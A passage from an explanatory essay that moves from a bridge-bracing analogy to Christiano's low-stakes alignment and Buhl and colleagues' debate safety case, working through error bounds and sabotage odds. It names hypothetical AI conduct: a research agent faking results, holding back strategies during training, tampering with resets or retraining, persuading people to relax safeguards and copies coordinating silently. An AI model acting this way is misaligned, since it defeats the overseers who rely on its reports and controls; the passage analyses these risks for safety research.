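The reviewer can also limit the claim to what the sample covered. Pólya's conjecture, for example, is true if limited to numbers below 906 million. The reviewer can certify "braced" only for designs in the catalogue, and builders can take any other design to an engineer. This excludes cases the sample could never draw, but it doesn't fix the problem of different proportions, so windy-site designs still need their own sample.

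The boundary is harder to draw when the population comes from a generator or when builders modify designs. A design can be within the population's range on every feature the reviewer can measure, such as span, weight and material, and still be unlike anything in the population. For example, a catalogue might include long bridges and wooden bridges but no long wooden ones. Even a catalogue of a million designs can't contain every combination of twenty yes-or-no features, because there are 1,048,576. Writing down the range of each feature, as Deming made engineers do for stress before a test, is therefore not enough to define the boundary.

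Restricting the range also makes a new concept less useful, since it may be most valuable for designs that nobody has tried. Someone who wants to extend "braced" to railway bridges can draw a new sample from a list of them, and 299 tests without a wrong prediction would give the same limit on the error rate there.

### Using the concept where single errors are affordable

The remaining option is to accept that some errors will get through and use the concept only where a few of them can't do much harm. *Low stakes alignment*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defines this condition for AI systems. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and only its average behavior over a long period matters. Developers can then keep collecting new cases and retraining the AI on them. When the cases change, the AI makes more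 mistakes until it adapts, but the total harm is small because each mistake does so little.

Christiano measures the loss by comparison with an AI that always acts as its developers intend. The aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions within a constant multiple of

ρk√T,

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost and k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up. With 100 times as many decisions, the limit on the total loss rises only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such a bound for some simple kinds of learning but not for neural networks, where Christiano argues only that something similar is plausible.

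The bound also assumes that the training signal is correct. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) add a second term, ρeT, for the share e of decisions that training leaves wrong. This term grows in proportion to T, so retraining on more cases won't remove mistakes that the judges never notice.

#### The argument in the debate safety case

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where people plan to use it. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it hands over something like a research paper, and the company resets the data center. Their argument has four main claims:

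1. Training by debate, with a simulated human as the judge, has taught the agent to debate nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε during use, because the company keeps training the agent on the cases that come up.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim is why a bound on the error rate can be enough. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as the most damaging action available and ask how many such actions the agent would need for successful sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions, the agent will reach that number in about one period in five million, but if it takes only five, the agent will reach it in 97% of periods.

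The result depends heavily on the independence assumed in this calculation. If one period in 100 consists entirely of bad actions and the others contain none, the overall error rate is still 1%, but sabotage succeeds in one period in 100. Errors could also add up over several periods. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to prevent this, but note that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

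The earlier claims need strong assumptions too. The agent must not hold back good strategies during training to avoid having them reinforced, and nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm this. Human judgments must be free of large systematic errors, and dishonest debaters must not be able to win with arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. In an online discussion of the sketch, Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, called the low-stakes claim its "weakest part", particularly because the safeguards might not stay in place. For example, the agent could persuade people to relax them, or it could tamper with the continued training.

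If a single error can be catastrophic, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third also fails, because retraining after the error comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking actions before the agent carries them out, which might keep the error rate down but wouldn't make the remaining errors tolerable.

Builders can't rely on "braced" alone to decide which bridges to open, because one collapse can kill people. But an engineering firm could use it to choose 100 designs for its engineers to analyze fully. If 30 turn out to be weak because the firm works mostly at windy sites, the firm loses the time spent on those 30, and its engineers learn that the concept fails at windy sites.
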